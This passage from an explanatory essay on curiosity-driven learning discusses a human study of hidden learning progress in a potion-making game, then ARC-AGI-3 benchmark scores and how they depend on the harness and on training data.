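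*Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning* (Molinaro, Colas and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on whether people also respond to progress that their results don't show yet. In the paper's example, someone trying to open a combination lock has a success rate of zero until they find the right combination, but each wrong one leaves fewer to try.

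The experiment was a computer game in which 175 university students played alchemists. In each of 144 rounds, a player chose one of six potions, added ingredients in some order and learned only whether the recipe had worked. Some potions took two of the four available ingredients, which allows 4 × 3 = 12 recipes, and others took all four, which allows 24. The players received no outside reward for making a potion. Molinaro and colleagues tracked hidden progress through the share of recipes still to try:

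**share left = 1 − (different recipes tried / recipes possible)**

After nine different failures with a two-ingredient potion, the share is 0.25, while the player's success rate is still 0. The share drops to 0 once the player finds the recipe.

Molinaro and colleagues then fitted five models to the players' choices and scored how well each explained them, with the scores adding up to about 1. All five models included the player's current success with each potion. The model that added only the share left scored 0.63. The one that added both the share left and a preference for potions that build on one another scored 0.22, and the one that added observed progress scored 0.12. On average, players preferred potions that they seldom got right but were close to solving.

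The comparison favoured hidden progress in some ways. The game had a short list of possible recipes, and a wrong recipe never worked later, so players could cross it off. The measure of observed progress was also rather crude, since it compared each attempt with the one before and then smoothed the result. A longer window might have explained the choices better. Every potion had a recipe, so the experiment can't show how people would respond to a potion that worked at random.

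Modirshanechi and colleagues found that participants kept returning to a random source of new images, much as an agent with a novelty bonus would. This seems to conflict with the evidence that people follow learning progress, but a stream of new images always has something new to look at, whereas an activity that can't be learned offers mostly repeated failure. People may well respond to both novelty and progress, with the balance depending on the options available.

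None of these experiments justifies a particular reward for machines. They show what people choose, which may not be what would teach them most. The participants who kept returning to random images, for example, were making the mistake that designers are trying to prevent. In the potion game, the most efficient group of learners relied more on hidden progress than the others did, but the experiment doesn't show that this made them learn faster. Eight participants instead kept making a few potions they had already mastered. They succeeded in 67% of the rounds in which they chose the potion, but only 46% of the time in the final test, where they couldn't choose.

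Hidden progress is still worth trying in an agent, because ordinary progress rewards don't count learning that hasn't yet reduced the error. It is a simple form of information gain. If 12 recipes are equally likely, ruling one out gives log₂(12/11), or about 0.13 bits, of information. In the noise room, an agent with a finite list of possible rules would rule them all out and then stop receiving reward. But most environments don't come with such a list. Molinaro and colleagues recommend the idea for artificial agents, but they knew of no agent that used it and say that it still needs a general definition.

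### Games without instructions

A designer's own test contains only the kinds of rule the designer thought of. ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 turn-based games released in March 2026, can test an agent on rules that someone else invented. The games come without instructions, so a player must work out the controls, rules and goal by acting. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people with no prior knowledge solved all of the games, while every leading model tested at launch scored below 1%.

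The score for each level depends on how many actions the agent needs:

**level score = (human's actions / agent's actions)², up to a maximum of 1**

The formula compares the agent with the second-best of ten first-time human players. An agent that takes twice as many actions as this player scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Thinking between actions does not lower the score. The formula therefore rewards efficient exploration and penalises an agent that keeps exploring out of curiosity after it knows enough to win.

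Scores rose quickly during 2026, but they depend heavily on the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and decides what the model can remember:

| Model | Official harness at the time | Harness that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, best at launch | 0.37% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

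The GPT-6 Astra scores come from *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) by ARC Prize, which runs the test. In ARC Prize's standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The other harness preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize also reports that the model used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. Constantin (2026) adds in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that ARC Prize revised five of its metrics after the launch.

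TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (November 2026) reported that a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was the first to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3. This is a press report, and how much the score improves on September's result depends on the harness.

High scores on ARC-AGI-3 don't show that the reward used to train a model is a good way to teach a machine to learn unfamiliar rules, partly because the scores also depend on the harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose when the company let the model retain its reasoning and condense its history. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the official harness had discarded the model's reasoning after each action. The score rose from 7.8% to 38.3% with the same model and therefore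 the same training reward.

Training data can have a similar effect. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public and hasn't explained the model's improvement. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* calls it plausible that the company had people label examples from similar puzzles, or used reinforcement learning to reward exploration and the discovery of rules. Either could raise the score. The second wouldn't require an intrinsic reward, because a task reward for winning many unfamiliar games might teach a model to explore them.

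Results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, give some support to the idea that the model had practised on similar games. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before its first move, but in one that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8. Witness's creator says this pattern fits training on data from the same genre, although his test can't identify what data Anthropic used.

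To show that a reward caused a high score, a designer would have to train copies of one model that differ only in the reward, as Taïga and colleagues did with the Atari bonuses. The copies would play the same unfamiliar games in the same harness, alongside a copy that had chosen its training tasks uniformly at random.
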